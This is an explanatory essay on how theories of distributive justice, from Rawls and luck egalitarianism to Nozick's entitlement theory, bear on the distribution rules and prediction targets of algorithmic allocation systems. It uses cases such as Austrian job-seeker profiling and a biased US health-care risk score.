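# Encoding distributive justice in AI decision systems: which theory of fairness to implement

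## What an allocation system does and what theories of justice say

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy about who should receive which benefits and carry which burdens in a society. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in relation to laws, taxes and economic institutions, but the same question now arises in software. An allocation system is a program that decides, or advises on, who receives how much of a scarce good or a burden. Public bodies use such programs to pick students for tutoring, assign public housing and decide which communities get a new vaccine early (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026, *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*).

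Every allocation system follows some rule about who should get what, even if its designers never thought of the rule as a moral one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, a government that leaves its policies unchanged because people disagree about justice is likewise taking a moral position, since it treats the present distribution as better than the available alternatives.

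### Prediction and distribution rule

An employment agency may have fewer training places than job seekers. It might want to give the places to people who will still be out of work in six months, but it can't observe this when a person registers, so it predicts it. Its analysts fit a statistical model to the records of past job seekers, linking information recorded at registration (age, education, earlier jobs and spells of unemployment) to later employment. The model then produces a score for each new job seeker.

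Besides a score, the agency needs a distribution rule to assign training places. This is the part of the system that turns facts or predictions about people into shares or priorities. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) writes such rules in one general form: allocate amount R of the resource to person X if and only if X has attribute Y. The paper calls Y the target. If the agency can't look Y up, it uses a predicted value instead, and a wrong prediction leads to a wrong allocation.

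Suppose the model gives three job seekers an 80, a 45 and a 15 percent chance of finding work within six months, and the agency has one training place to give. The agency could use the same predictions and still choose differently depending on its aim. If it wants to help the person with the poorest prospects, it gives the place to the person at 15 percent. If it believes that training does most for people with middling prospects, it gives the place to the person at 45 percent. It could also hold a lottery.

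*Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Austria's public employment service developed from 2015 on. The model used thirteen characteristics, including gender, age, nationality, education, health and childcare duties, to estimate how likely a person was to spend at least three of the next seven months in unsubsidised work, and how likely they were to spend at least six of the next 24 months in it. People with at least a 66 percent chance on the short-term measure went into a high-prospects group, people with less than a 25 percent chance on the long-term measure went into a low-prospects group, and nearly everyone else went into a middle group. The service decided separately how to distribute help among the groups. It planned to concentrate its own counselling, costly training and employment programmes on the middle group and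 to offer the low group cheaper outside counselling, because it reasoned that people with high prospects would find work anyway and people with low prospects would benefit too little.

The scores did not dictate that choice, and its effects depended on who was in each group. The short-term part of the Austrian model predicted lower chances of finding work for women. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that if an agency used such a model to favour people with low predicted chances, women would be more likely than men to get extensive support, but if it favoured people with medium chances, women could be less likely to get it. They add that many countries appear to target support at the people with the highest risk of long-term unemployment.

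Eppel and colleagues then tested the reasoning behind the Austrian rule. They reconstructed the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the new sorting had influenced who got help, and used statistical matching to estimate how much four kinds of programme improved people's chances of unsubsidised work. Wage subsidies and publicly created jobs helped the low group more than the middle group. Results for training were mixed, and only those for courses from outside providers gave some support for the planned shift. These estimates come from past records, not a randomised trial, but they suggest that even with better prediction, the rule would have moved money away from people who, on the whole, gained at least as much from it.

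The system never went into use. The Austrian data protection authority stopped it in August 2020, and the service had to delete everything it had built. In September 2025 a federal court ruled for the service because its advisers could override the software and kept the final decision, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The head of the service, Johannes Kopf, still ruled out reviving it. He said that too much time had passed and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regressions, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Sweden's employment service already uses AI to assess job seekers for a support programme, Rusta och matcha ("equip and match"). In November 2026, Lund (2026) reported in *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI* that the Swedish privacy authority was opening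 a review of the tool. The authority wants to know whether using the tool breaks the law and whether the job seekers learned of it, according to Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026).

The problem also has a compact mathematical form, which Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues use. Let x be what the agency knows about a job seeker, y the outcome it cares about, and π(x) the probability that a person with record x gets a place. Let u be the value of giving or withholding a place, and α the share of job seekers that the agency can serve. The agency then looks for the policy π that solves

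maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ α,

where E is the average over all job seekers. Suppose u counts one point for every place that goes to somebody who stays unemployed beyond some cut-off. Then the best policy is to estimate each person's probability of staying unemployed that long and to serve people from the highest probability downwards until the places run out.

The choice of u reflects a view about who should benefit, and it can also change how much the agency should spend on prediction. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated cash transfers with survey data on 4,694 Ethiopian households. When the aim was to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, the best plan for a growing budget expanded data collection and the number of recipients together. When they gave more weight to gains for poorer households, the best plan put much of the early money into data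 collection, because distinguishing the very poor from the poor mattered more.

Kuppler and colleagues think most of the moral choices belong in the distribution rule, and they count the choice of target as part of that rule. They think the prediction should describe the world accurately, including its injustices. If women stay unemployed longer because employers discriminate against them, an accurate model will predict longer unemployment for women, and a rule that serves the people at highest risk will give women more places. Group fairness metrics compare error rates or selection rates between groups such as men and women, but they do not by themselves determine who should get how much, which is the question theories of distributive justice are meant to answer.

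### Luck

Much of the disagreement between the theories is about luck. John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped the modern debate, described a person's starting point in life as the outcome of a social lottery for the family and class they are born into and a natural lottery for their inborn talents and health. Circumstances are features like these, for which a person is not responsible.

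Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck from brute luck, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains. Option luck is how a deliberate gamble turns out, such as buying a lottery ticket, when the person should have anticipated the risk and could have declined it. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out, such as going blind from a genetic condition. If someone who goes blind could have bought suitable insurance and chose not to, the blindness is still bad brute luck, but the resulting poverty is partly option luck.

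### Seven views of a just distribution

Some theories can judge a distribution from how much people have, without asking how they came to have it.

**Strict egalitarianism** is the view that everyone should have the same level of material goods. On this view, inheritance, lucky investments and larger contributions don't entitle anyone to more. Some versions require equality only at a starting point and then let people use their shares as they like.

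**Prioritarianism** is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how much others have. In the basic version, it doesn't matter whether bad luck or bad decisions made someone poor, past contributions earn nothing extra, and an inheritance counts as part of what a person owns.

**Sufficientarianism** is the view that what matters is that everyone has enough. On this view, inequality among people above that threshold is not a concern, whether it came from inheritance, luck or work. Most sufficientarians think people are entitled to the minimum even if their own choices made them poor.

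**Rawls's difference principle** permits inequality only where it most benefits the least advantaged. People may gain from lucky births or talents on those terms, and a productive person may earn more if the prospect of higher pay improves the position of the people at the bottom. Rawls meant the principle for the basic institutions of a society. Applied directly to a single allocation, it becomes maximin, the rule that the worst-off person should be as well off as possible.

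The remaining theories need to know something about how people came to have what they have, or what they did to get it.

**Libertarianism**, in Robert Nozick's 1974 version, rests on his entitlement theory, under which holdings are just if people justly acquired them or received them by voluntary transfer, such as a bequest, from somebody entitled to them. Luck may affect what a person is entitled to, but Nozick denied that this weakens the entitlement. People keep what they make with their own labour and property because it is theirs, so contribution has no separate role.

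Under **desert theories**, people should get what they deserve because of some feature or action, called the desert base. For economic rewards, the usual bases are contribution to what a group produces, effort, and the burdens of the work. Receiving an inheritance involves none of these. Luck can still affect what people deserve, since how much they contribute depends partly on native talent.

**Luck egalitarianism** is the view that inequality is unjust when it comes from circumstances and acceptable when it comes from choices. Inherited wealth and inborn talent are circumstances, so a larger contribution justifies a larger share only to the extent that it reflects the person's choices, such as working longer hours. Dworkin accepted inequalities that result from option luck, meaning how the risks people choose to take turn out, while some other luck egalitarians would compensate people for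 some or all of their bad option luck.

Kuppler and colleagues apply several of these views to the employment agency. A strict egalitarian rule would ensure that all job seekers eventually get equal service. A sufficientarian rule would focus on people whose resources fall below a fixed threshold, and a prioritarian rule would rank people by economic hardship or social exclusion. A desert-based rule might reward earlier contributions to public welfare or, with a different basis for desert, favour historically marginalised groups. These rules need different data, and a model trained to predict unemployment six months from now provides little of it.

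### The running case

An example with three people lets readers compare the theories on the same facts. Ana, Ben and Chloe each inherit some coins and choose how many to invest. Luck then multiplies each investment by a different number.

| | Inherits | Invests | Does not invest | Multiplier | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 30 | 30 | 6 | 180 |
| Ben | 30 | 30 | 0 | 4 | 120 |
| Chloe | 20 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 60 |
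| Total | 110 | 80 | 30 | | 360 |

An allocation system must divide the 360 coins that the three produced. Ana keeps the 30 coins she did not invest, which are not part of the total. The case adapts economists' production experiments, such as the one in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), and adds unequal inheritances.

The example separates several factors that usually occur together in real life. Ana and Ben each invest 30 coins, which is half of what Ana has and everything Ben has. Chloe also invests everything she has, but it is less than 30 coins. Ana has the largest inheritance and the highest multiplier, so her 180 coins reflect her starting wealth, her decision to invest and her luck. The system has all the facts and doesn't need to predict anything, so any remaining disagreement is about the distribution rule.

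### Three ways to choose the rule

Kuppler and colleagues conclude that no single distribution rule is right for every context, and that political philosophy has not converged on one theory and probably never will. A system's designer still has to give it a rule, and can do this in three ways.

One option is to implement a single theory, so that the system divides the 360 coins as, say, a libertarian or a luck egalitarian would. Another is to combine several principles in one rule, for example by guaranteeing each person a minimum and dividing the rest according to contribution. The designer then has to decide how high the minimum should be, and none of the principles alone determines it.

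The last is to aggregate verdicts. Each theory first yields its own complete division of the coins, and a procedure such as a vote or a weighted average then combines these divisions into one. The weights can be credences, the probabilities the designer assigns to each theory being correct. The verdicts can also come from people instead of theories, including Ana, Ben and Chloe.

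## Stating what is distributed, to whom, and what the system predicts

Turning a theory of justice into a distribution rule requires first settling what the system distributes, who may claim it, how much there is, where people start from and what the system should predict. Each of these decisions can favour one theory over another before anyone writes the rule, even though they look like technical details.

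### The good, the claimants, the budget and the starting point

The good being distributed can be a burden. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud whose accusations fell disproportionately on low-income families and minorities. Escaping a burden is a benefit, so the same theories cover both. It also matters whether the good can be divided, as coins can and a kidney can't. If a rule demands equal treatment and the good is indivisible, the nearest substitute is a lottery that gives each of n claimants the same chance, X/n, of receiving one of the X units, according to *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022).

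The institution usually decides who counts as a claimant. Only registered job seekers can compete for an employment agency's training places, even if an unregistered person is worse off. The institution often chooses the budget too. The supply of some goods, such as Picasso paintings, is fixed, but an agency could usually buy more training places by spending less on something else.

Choosing a starting point means deciding whether past holdings count. Suppose the system in the running case aims at equality. If only the 360 coins count, Ana, Ben and Chloe receive 120 each, and Ana ends up with 150 because she still has the 30 coins she did not invest. If those 30 coins count too, there are 390 coins to equalise and everyone should end up with 130, so Ana receives 100 and the other two receive 130 each. An egalitarian could defend either division, so the designer has to say which kind of equality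 the system is for. The formal versions of equality, sufficiency and priority that Kuppler and colleagues give all refer to the resources a person already has, so a system that records only what it hands out can't apply them.

Real programmes often leave these points vague. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that Johnson and Zhang studied how American authorities rank applicants for housing vouchers and found a loose mix of aims, including old ideas about the "deserving poor", local ties and health needs. The ranking was not based on a formal statement of the housing outcomes that the vouchers should achieve.

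### How a target carries a theory

A target stands in for something that people can't measure directly, such as need or desert. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* suggests life expectancy as a measure of need for a kidney, and the probability of repayment as a measure of desert for a loan.

The best-known example of a badly chosen stand-in comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, while for others above the 55th, their own doctors were asked to consider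 them for the program.

The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients to their medical records. At the 97th percentile of the scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, but at the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The researchers point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and childcare, and to how patients and doctors interact, including distrust and discrimination. A model that predicted costs correctly would therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient.

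To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated swaps at the cut-off. They replaced healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this rise to changing the target, but the researchers tested that separately, and the effect was smaller. They trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted:

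| Target | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models were reasonable by the usual standards of prediction. Doctors' judgment raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulated random draw at the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent.

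Each target suits a different view of what the programme is for. Total cost suits an insurer that wants to save money where it spends most. The number of chronic conditions comes closer to need. Neither measures how much a patient would gain from the extra care, which is what somebody who wants the greatest total benefit should care about. The hospitals assumed that the sickest patients would gain most, but the Austrian job-seeker evaluation shows that such assumptions can fail. There were still good reasons to choose cost. It is well measured, every insurer records it, and the Society of Actuaries used it to judge the ten most widely used programs of this type. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats the target as a natural result of the data that institutions produce, where a machine learning researcher might see only naivety. Even so, the choice disadvantaged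 patients who had received too little care in the past.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. New York's regulators called on Optum, the company behind the program, to stop using it or produce evidence against the findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. This seems inconsistent with the statement in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that no regulator had a rule the program had broken, although regulators can demand evidence without finding that a rule was broken.

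Later research has extended the concern to the formulas that set payments to Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans within the American public insurance programme for older people. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two methods for achieving fairer levels of spending for minority groups. In tests on records of more than 4.3 million people, both methods reached those levels without making predictions less accurate.

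### Group fairness metrics and why they conflict

Group fairness metrics are the usual way of checking such systems. Write D = 1 if the system selects a person, Y = 1 if the person really has the target feature, and A for the person's group. Three kinds of metric are common:

- Equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | A) is the same for every group.
- Equal error rates: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A), the true positive rate, and P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A), the false positive rate, are the same for every group. Researchers call equality of the true positive rate alone "equality of opportunity".
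- Calibration: people with the same score are equally likely to have the target feature, whatever their group. For a plain yes-or-no decision, this means that P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) and P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A) are the same for every group.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men register with an employment agency, and 50 of the women and 20 of the men will still be out of work in six months. These shares, 50 and 20 percent, are the groups' base rates. In both groups, the agency's system selects 80 percent of the people who will stay unemployed and wrongly selects 20 percent of the others.

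| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay unemployed, selected | 40 | 16 |
| Will stay unemployed, not selected | 10 | 4 |
| Will find work, selected | 10 | 16 |
| Will find work, not selected | 40 | 64 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Selected people who will stay unemployed | 80% | 50% |
| Unselected people who will stay unemployed | 20% | 6% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates are not, and the system isn't calibrated either. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The selection rate is

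tp + f(1 − p) = f + p(t − f).

If t and f are the same for women and men while p differs, their selection rates can match only when t = f. The system is then equally likely to select someone who will stay unemployed and someone who won't, so it selects no more accurately than a lottery would.

Among the people selected, the odds of staying unemployed are

(t / f) × p / (1 − p).

This is 4 × 1, or four to one, for women and 4 × ¼, or one to one, for men. If error rates are equal, a system that does better than chance can make these odds the same for both groups only by never selecting anyone who would have found work. To match the figures for unselected people too, it must also never miss anyone who will stay unemployed. A system that predicted perfectly would meet both conditions, but it would select 50 women and 20 men.

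The system can't satisfy both equal selection rates and calibration here, because women and men have different overall rates of unemployment. If it selected the same share of each group, and if selected women had the same risk as selected men and unselected women the same risk as unselected men, the overall rates would have to be equal. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* credits the discovery of such conflicts to 2016 papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues.

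Results on these metrics also depend on which outcome is the target. In the health-care study, later costs for patients in the top 5 percent of risk scores averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so the program passed a calibration test on cost, though it failed the same test on health.

### Which theories the metrics fit

Kuppler and colleagues find that theories of justice provide very little basis for choosing between the metrics. They conclude that equality-of-opportunity metrics suit allocation by deservingness but fail where the aim is equality, sufficiency or priority.

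They treat selection rates and error rates separately. They interpret equal selection rates as a luck egalitarian idea, because sex and ethnicity are matters of luck and differences that come from them should not affect who gets what. Equal rates make sense if the agency wants to reward past contributions and discrimination has held women's contributions down, but much less sense if it wants to help people in need. Suppose it has 70 places and perfect predictions. Equal selection rates would give 35 places to women and 35 to men, so 15 women who will stay unemployed would go without, while 15 men who would have found work anyway would get places. When need differs between groups, equal selection rates therefore work against both sufficiency and priority.

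Other researchers had linked the metric of equal selection rates to egalitarianism. Kuppler and colleagues reply that strict egalitarianism compares all individuals, while this metric compares only a few chosen groups.

Kuppler and colleagues think these error-rate metrics apply equality of opportunity to the wrong thing. Equality of opportunity allows people with different qualifications to fare differently, so it would allow more mistakes about people who will stay unemployed than about people who won't. They see no reason why anyone should deserve a higher risk of a mistake, and prefer that everyone face the same risk. But mistakes differ in how much harm they do, and equal accuracy hides this difference. In the example, the system is right about 80 percent of the women and 80 percent of the men, but 10 of the 20 mistakes about women deny a place to someone who will stay unemployed, compared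 with only four of the 20 about men.

### Claims and patterns of justice

Later frameworks make the costs and benefits explicit. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) builds a fairness metric from four choices: how much each decision helps or harms a person, which groups to compare, who has an equal claim, and what a just distribution looks like. The feature that separates people with different claims is the "claim differentiator", J, and could stand for need, merit or desert. The designer then compares the average benefit U between groups, but only among people with the same claim:

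E(U | J = j, A = a).

The last choice is the "pattern of justice". It can be equality, maximin, priority for the worse-off group or a minimum for every group, as the companion paper *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) sets out. The common metrics are special cases of this framework, and all of them use equality as the pattern. If a bank equalises approval rates between men and women who would repay, it assumes that a loan is worth the same to each of them and that people who would default have no claim. It also accepts equality even when this leaves both men and women worse off.

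Suppose a training place is worth 3 points to someone who would otherwise stay unemployed, but takes 1 point from someone who would have found work, because the course delays them. On the agency's figures, the average gain is then 1.10 points for women and 0.32 for men. If everyone has an equal claim, an egalitarian will call this unfair to men. If only people who will stay unemployed have a claim, the average is 2.4 points in both groups and the objection no longer applies.

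The starting point matters here as well. A maximin rule that looks only at gains from the programme would favour men, whose average gain is lower, at 0.32 points. Adding 10 points for everyone who would find work without help, to reflect how much better off they are, brings the averages to 6.10 points for women and 8.32 for men, so the same rule then favours women. The framework can represent either view, but its users must choose one.

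Group averages can also hide what happens to individuals. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, considered every possible rule for yes-or-no decisions and identified those that give the best available combinations of group fairness and value to the decision maker. These rules always apply cut-offs to the predicted probability of success, and the cut-offs can differ between groups. Under some measures of fairness, the best rule selects people below a cut-off instead of above it. An applicant can then lose out to someone in the same group with a lower predicted probability of success. This is hard to reconcile with theories of justice, which are typically about individuals, as *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) observes in developing its "approximate justice" view of imperfect predictions.

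### Whether theories of social justice apply to a single system

A more basic objection to using these theories is that Rawls, Nozick and Dworkin wrote about the institutions of a whole society, while a lender or clinic controls only a small part of anyone's life. It doesn't know what its applicants receive elsewhere, and it can't change the tax system. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* therefore treats the allocation problems it studies as "local justice", Jon Elster's term for how individual institutions share out goods. It finds that theories for whole societies give little guidance on these problems, and turns to four narrower principles: equality, desert, need and efficiency.

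Iason Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a reason to apply the larger theories anyway. Gabriel starts from Rawls's idea of the basic structure, the major institutions that assign rights and divide the advantages of cooperation. He argues that these institutions now consist of people and technology working together, and that AI increasingly shapes how they treat people in welfare, credit, insurance and criminal justice.

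Rawls had two grounds for holding an institution to principles of justice, and Gabriel thinks both apply to AI decision systems. First, society needs the institution to maintain "background justice" by stopping many separate choices and transactions from adding up to inequalities that threaten people's equal standing. Second, the institution profoundly affects people's life chances. The difference principle would then require an AI system to leave the worst-off at least as well off as any other available design would. Gabriel adds that taxing and redistributing afterwards is not enough, partly because Rawls also cared about self-respect, which money can't fully restore.

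Gabriel concedes that the case is "somewhat inconclusive" for AI outside these key institutions. Search engines and recommendation systems may affect people deeply, but it is less clear that they help maintain background justice. Gabriel thinks that even AI outside the key institutions must not undermine just institutions.

Even if credit as a whole belongs to the basic structure, it does not follow that every lender must apply the difference principle to its own customers, since a legislature could pursue that aim through rules for all lenders. This distinction between the whole and its parts matters less when many institutions use the same software. By industry estimates, programs like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied scored roughly 200 million Americans a year. A prediction target used on that scale works much like a public policy, and a clinic that buys the software may have little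 control over it. Elster's local justice approach does not settle which principles institutions ought to choose, because it only describes how they choose them.

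## Libertarian rules: ownership, voluntary transfer and inheritance

The designer of a libertarian system has to establish who, if anyone, already owns a thing before the system can divide it. If it has an owner, the owner decides who gets it, and the system only carries out that decision. The best-known version of this view is Robert Nozick's entitlement theory, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

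### The entitlement theory

Nozick adds a third principle, rectification, to just acquisition and voluntary transfer. It covers what to do when someone got a holding in another way, such as theft or fraud. Entitlement depends on how people actually came by their holdings. Nozick points out that a thief isn't entitled to stolen goods just because his victims could have given them to him as presents.

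Nozick's account of acquisition starts from John Locke, who held that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick doubted that this explains much, and asked whether pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea would make him the owner of the sea or just waste his juice. But he kept a version of Locke's condition that enough must be left for others, now called the Lockean proviso. In his version, taking an unowned thing creates no permanent property right if it makes other people worse off because they can no longer use it. So nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The same limit applies to someone who owns one of many water holes if all the others dry up. But a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may refuse to sell it, since other people can still get the chemicals.

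Nozick's main argument against rival theories is aimed at what he called patterned rules, which make shares vary with some feature of people, such as need, merit or effort. He imagines a society that has reached whatever distribution the reader favours. A million people then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The spectators were entitled to the money they paid, and third parties still have their shares. Nozick asks how the second distribution can be unjust if the first was just. To keep the pattern in place, the state would have to forbid such payments or keep taking the money back.

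This problem would arise in an allocation system that runs every month. Suppose the system gives Ana, Ben and Chloe 120 coins each, and Ben and Chloe each pay Ana 20 coins for investing lessons. Ana now has 160. If the system restores equality the next month, it takes away the 40 coins that the others chose to pay her.

The commentator Matt Bruenig argues in *The late Nozick warmed up to coercive violence* that enforcing property rights also takes constant state intervention, so he sees no special problem in intervening to keep a distributive pattern. In *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, the philosopher Peter Vallentyne (2011) questions how strong the rights Nozick defends are. Nozick argues that people lead separate lives, so nobody may be sacrificed for others. Vallentyne agrees that this supports rights of some kind, but they could be rights that weightier claims sometimes override.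 Nozick himself left open whether it is permissible to infringe them to prevent a catastrophe.

### The left-libertarian variant

Left-libertarians such as Hillel Steiner, Michael Otsuka and Peter Vallentyne share Nozick's belief in self-ownership. On this view, people own their bodies, talents and labour, and by extension what they produce with them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick (1938—2002)* explains. They disagree with him about land, minerals and other resources that nobody made. Steiner thinks each person is entitled to an equal share of the value of these resources, so anyone who takes more owes the others the difference. Otsuka would instead divide them so that everyone has an equal opportunity for wellbeing, which could give a disabled person a larger share.

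If the 110 coins that Ana, Ben and Chloe inherited were all income from a mine, Steiner's rule would entitle each of them to 36⅔. Ana would owe 16⅔ of her 60 coins to Chloe and 6⅔ to Ben. If the coins were their parents' wages, this particular claim would not arise.

The practical effect of this depends on how much wealth comes from nature. Nozick cites an estimate by the economist David Friedman that unimproved land and raw materials account for at most 5 percent of American national income. He adds that the estimate doesn't cover how much of today's wealth came from such income in the past.

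### Turning ownership into code

An entitlement rule requires records of title and consent, and it has three working parts.

The ledger check traces each holding back through its previous owners. Every entry should record the owner, how they got the holding, evidence that the previous owner agreed to the transfer, and a link to the previous entry. A holding passes the check if its owner acquired it justly when nobody owned it, received it voluntarily from someone whose own title to it passes, or received it as compensation for an injustice.

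A system that checks only for recorded thefts can miss property taken by mistake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a rolling pin that rolls downhill into the kitchen of a neighbour, who mistakes it for one he lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin still belongs to its first owner. Cohen thought Nozick's theory implied otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* rejects this reading, but agrees that Nozick says little about which steps do transfer ownership. He called each of his principles a complicated truth that he did not try to formulate. The programmer has to take the details from property and contract law, which may itself be unjust.

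The second part is a hard constraint on takings. Let eᵢ be what person i is entitled to, and xᵢ what the system would leave them with. Then

xᵢ ≥ eᵢ for every person i who has not agreed to accept less.

In the employment agency's problem, this constraint would be a separate limit, like the budget, rather than part of u, the value of each outcome. Nozick similarly thinks that rights in general limit the options society may choose from but don't help to rank them. If u instead deducted five points for every coin taken from Ana, the system would take her coins whenever someone else gained six points from each. Such a penalty is a softer rule, and would suit a designer who shares Vallentyne's doubts.

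The last part is a routine for rectifying past injustice. Nozick wanted to estimate what people would hold if the injustice had not happened, using a probability distribution over possible histories if necessary. Suppose Ana's grandfather stole 30 of the 60 coins she inherited from Ben's family. Without the theft, Ana would have inherited 30 coins and Ben 60. Ben invested everything he had at a multiplier of 4, so he would now hold 240 coins instead of 120.

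Ana's position without the theft is harder to reconstruct, because it depends on how much she would have invested. She actually invested 30 coins, half of her inheritance, and now holds 210. Without the theft, she would have inherited only 30 coins. If she had still invested half, she would have put in 15 coins, produced 90 and kept the other 15, for a total of 105. If she had still invested 30, she would hold 180. She therefore gained either 105 coins or 30 from a theft that cost Ben 120. If both histories are equally likely, her average gain is 67.5 coins. Nozick's theory does not settle whether Ana owes that amount or Ben's whole loss, or who should cover the difference.

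### Missing records and goods without an owner

Few real ledgers go back far enough to establish that a holding is just. A bank can check that a customer's deposit was lawful, but it can't show that every earlier owner of the money had a just title to it. Treating every gap in the record as proof of injustice would invalidate nearly all holdings, while ignoring the gaps would protect whoever gained from unrecorded injustices.

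At the end of his chapter on justice, Nozick suggests that societies lacking historical information might, as a rough rule of thumb, make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The rule assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off, and that the poorest group is the likeliest to include victims of the most serious injustices or their descendants. It resembles Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick attacks elsewhere in the book. He says this example may well be implausible. But he also says that until somebody has worked out what rectification requires in a particular society, his theory can't be used to condemn any scheme of transfer payments there, unless rectification clearly could not justify it. A designer therefore can't defend present holdings as just merely by pointing out that the records contain no injustice.

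A different problem arises when the good has no private owner. Nozick complains that other theories treat things as if they had appeared from nowhere, but he allows that the usual principles might be useful for things that really had. Taxes paid for training places and housing vouchers, so they didn't come from nowhere, but no job seeker or tenant has a prior title to one. A designer with libertarian sympathies could allocate them by auction, queue or contract terms.

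An auction relies on voluntary exchange and gives the good to whoever will pay most. Its fairness depends on whether the bidders' money is justly theirs, and someone must own the proceeds. If Ana, who has 210 coins, bids 90 for a radio licence, Chloe, who has 60, can't match her. A left-libertarian system could give each of the three people 30 coins from the sale, so Ana would pay 60 coins net.

A queue resembles first acquisition, because whoever arrives first gets the good. Queuing doesn't depend on money, but it favours people with free time or early information. If the good is vital and there is no other supply, the proviso also suggests limiting how much each person may take. Nozick discusses a traveller who reaches the only water in a desert several miles ahead of the others, and denies that they may claim all of it.

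Under contract terms, the people who pay for a good decide in advance how to share it. If members of a private insurance pool agreed to have the sickest treated first, a system that ranked them by need would be carrying out a libertarian agreement. This works less well for public agencies. A statute can supply the terms, but taxpayers have not individually consented to it, and Nozick objected to redistributive taxation itself. None of the three methods works well for benefits such as a lower crime rate, which people enjoy whether or not they have paid.

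### What the three investors agreed

In the running case, the product rule gives Ana 180 coins, Ben 120 and Chloe 60. Economists usually call this the libertarian division. In their production experiment, Cappelen and colleagues defined the libertarian ideal as people receiving exactly what they produced.

Nozick would look to the terms the three agreed. He lists "to each according to his marginal product" among the patterned rules he rejects, though he expects that people in a free market will often receive roughly the value they add. The same investments can therefore lead to different just divisions:

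| Agreement before investing | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps the return on their own investment | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| They pool returns in proportion to the amounts invested | 135 | 135 | 90 |
| They pool returns and divide them equally | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Chloe sells her return to Ana for 50 coins | 190 | 120 | 50 |

The equal division would be just on the same grounds as the product rule because Ana agreed to it, even though she gives up 60 coins. If Chloe sells her return and then regrets it, she can't reclaim the 10 coins she lost. The product rule is a reasonable default if the three invested separately and made no other agreement. It also resembles a desert rule that rewards contribution, but for Nozick, Ana's claim to her 180 coins doesn't depend on whether she deserves them.

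### The debate over inheritance

The agreements leave the inheritances of 60, 30 and 20 coins untouched. Nozick defended inheritance on the basis of the giver's right to transfer what they own. A parent who may spend 60 coins on a holiday may also give them to Ana. Nozick objected that patterned rules let people spend their shares on themselves but not on others, since even ordinary gifts within a family can disrupt the pattern.

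The heir, however, has usually done nothing to earn the money. Even Murray Rothbard, who rejected all taxation, accepts in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that the recipient of a gift has produced nothing in exchange. He objects to an inheritance tax because it falls entirely on accumulated capital. Nozick answers that recipients can be entitled to money they don't deserve. The giver must have a right to the money and usually has a reason for giving it.

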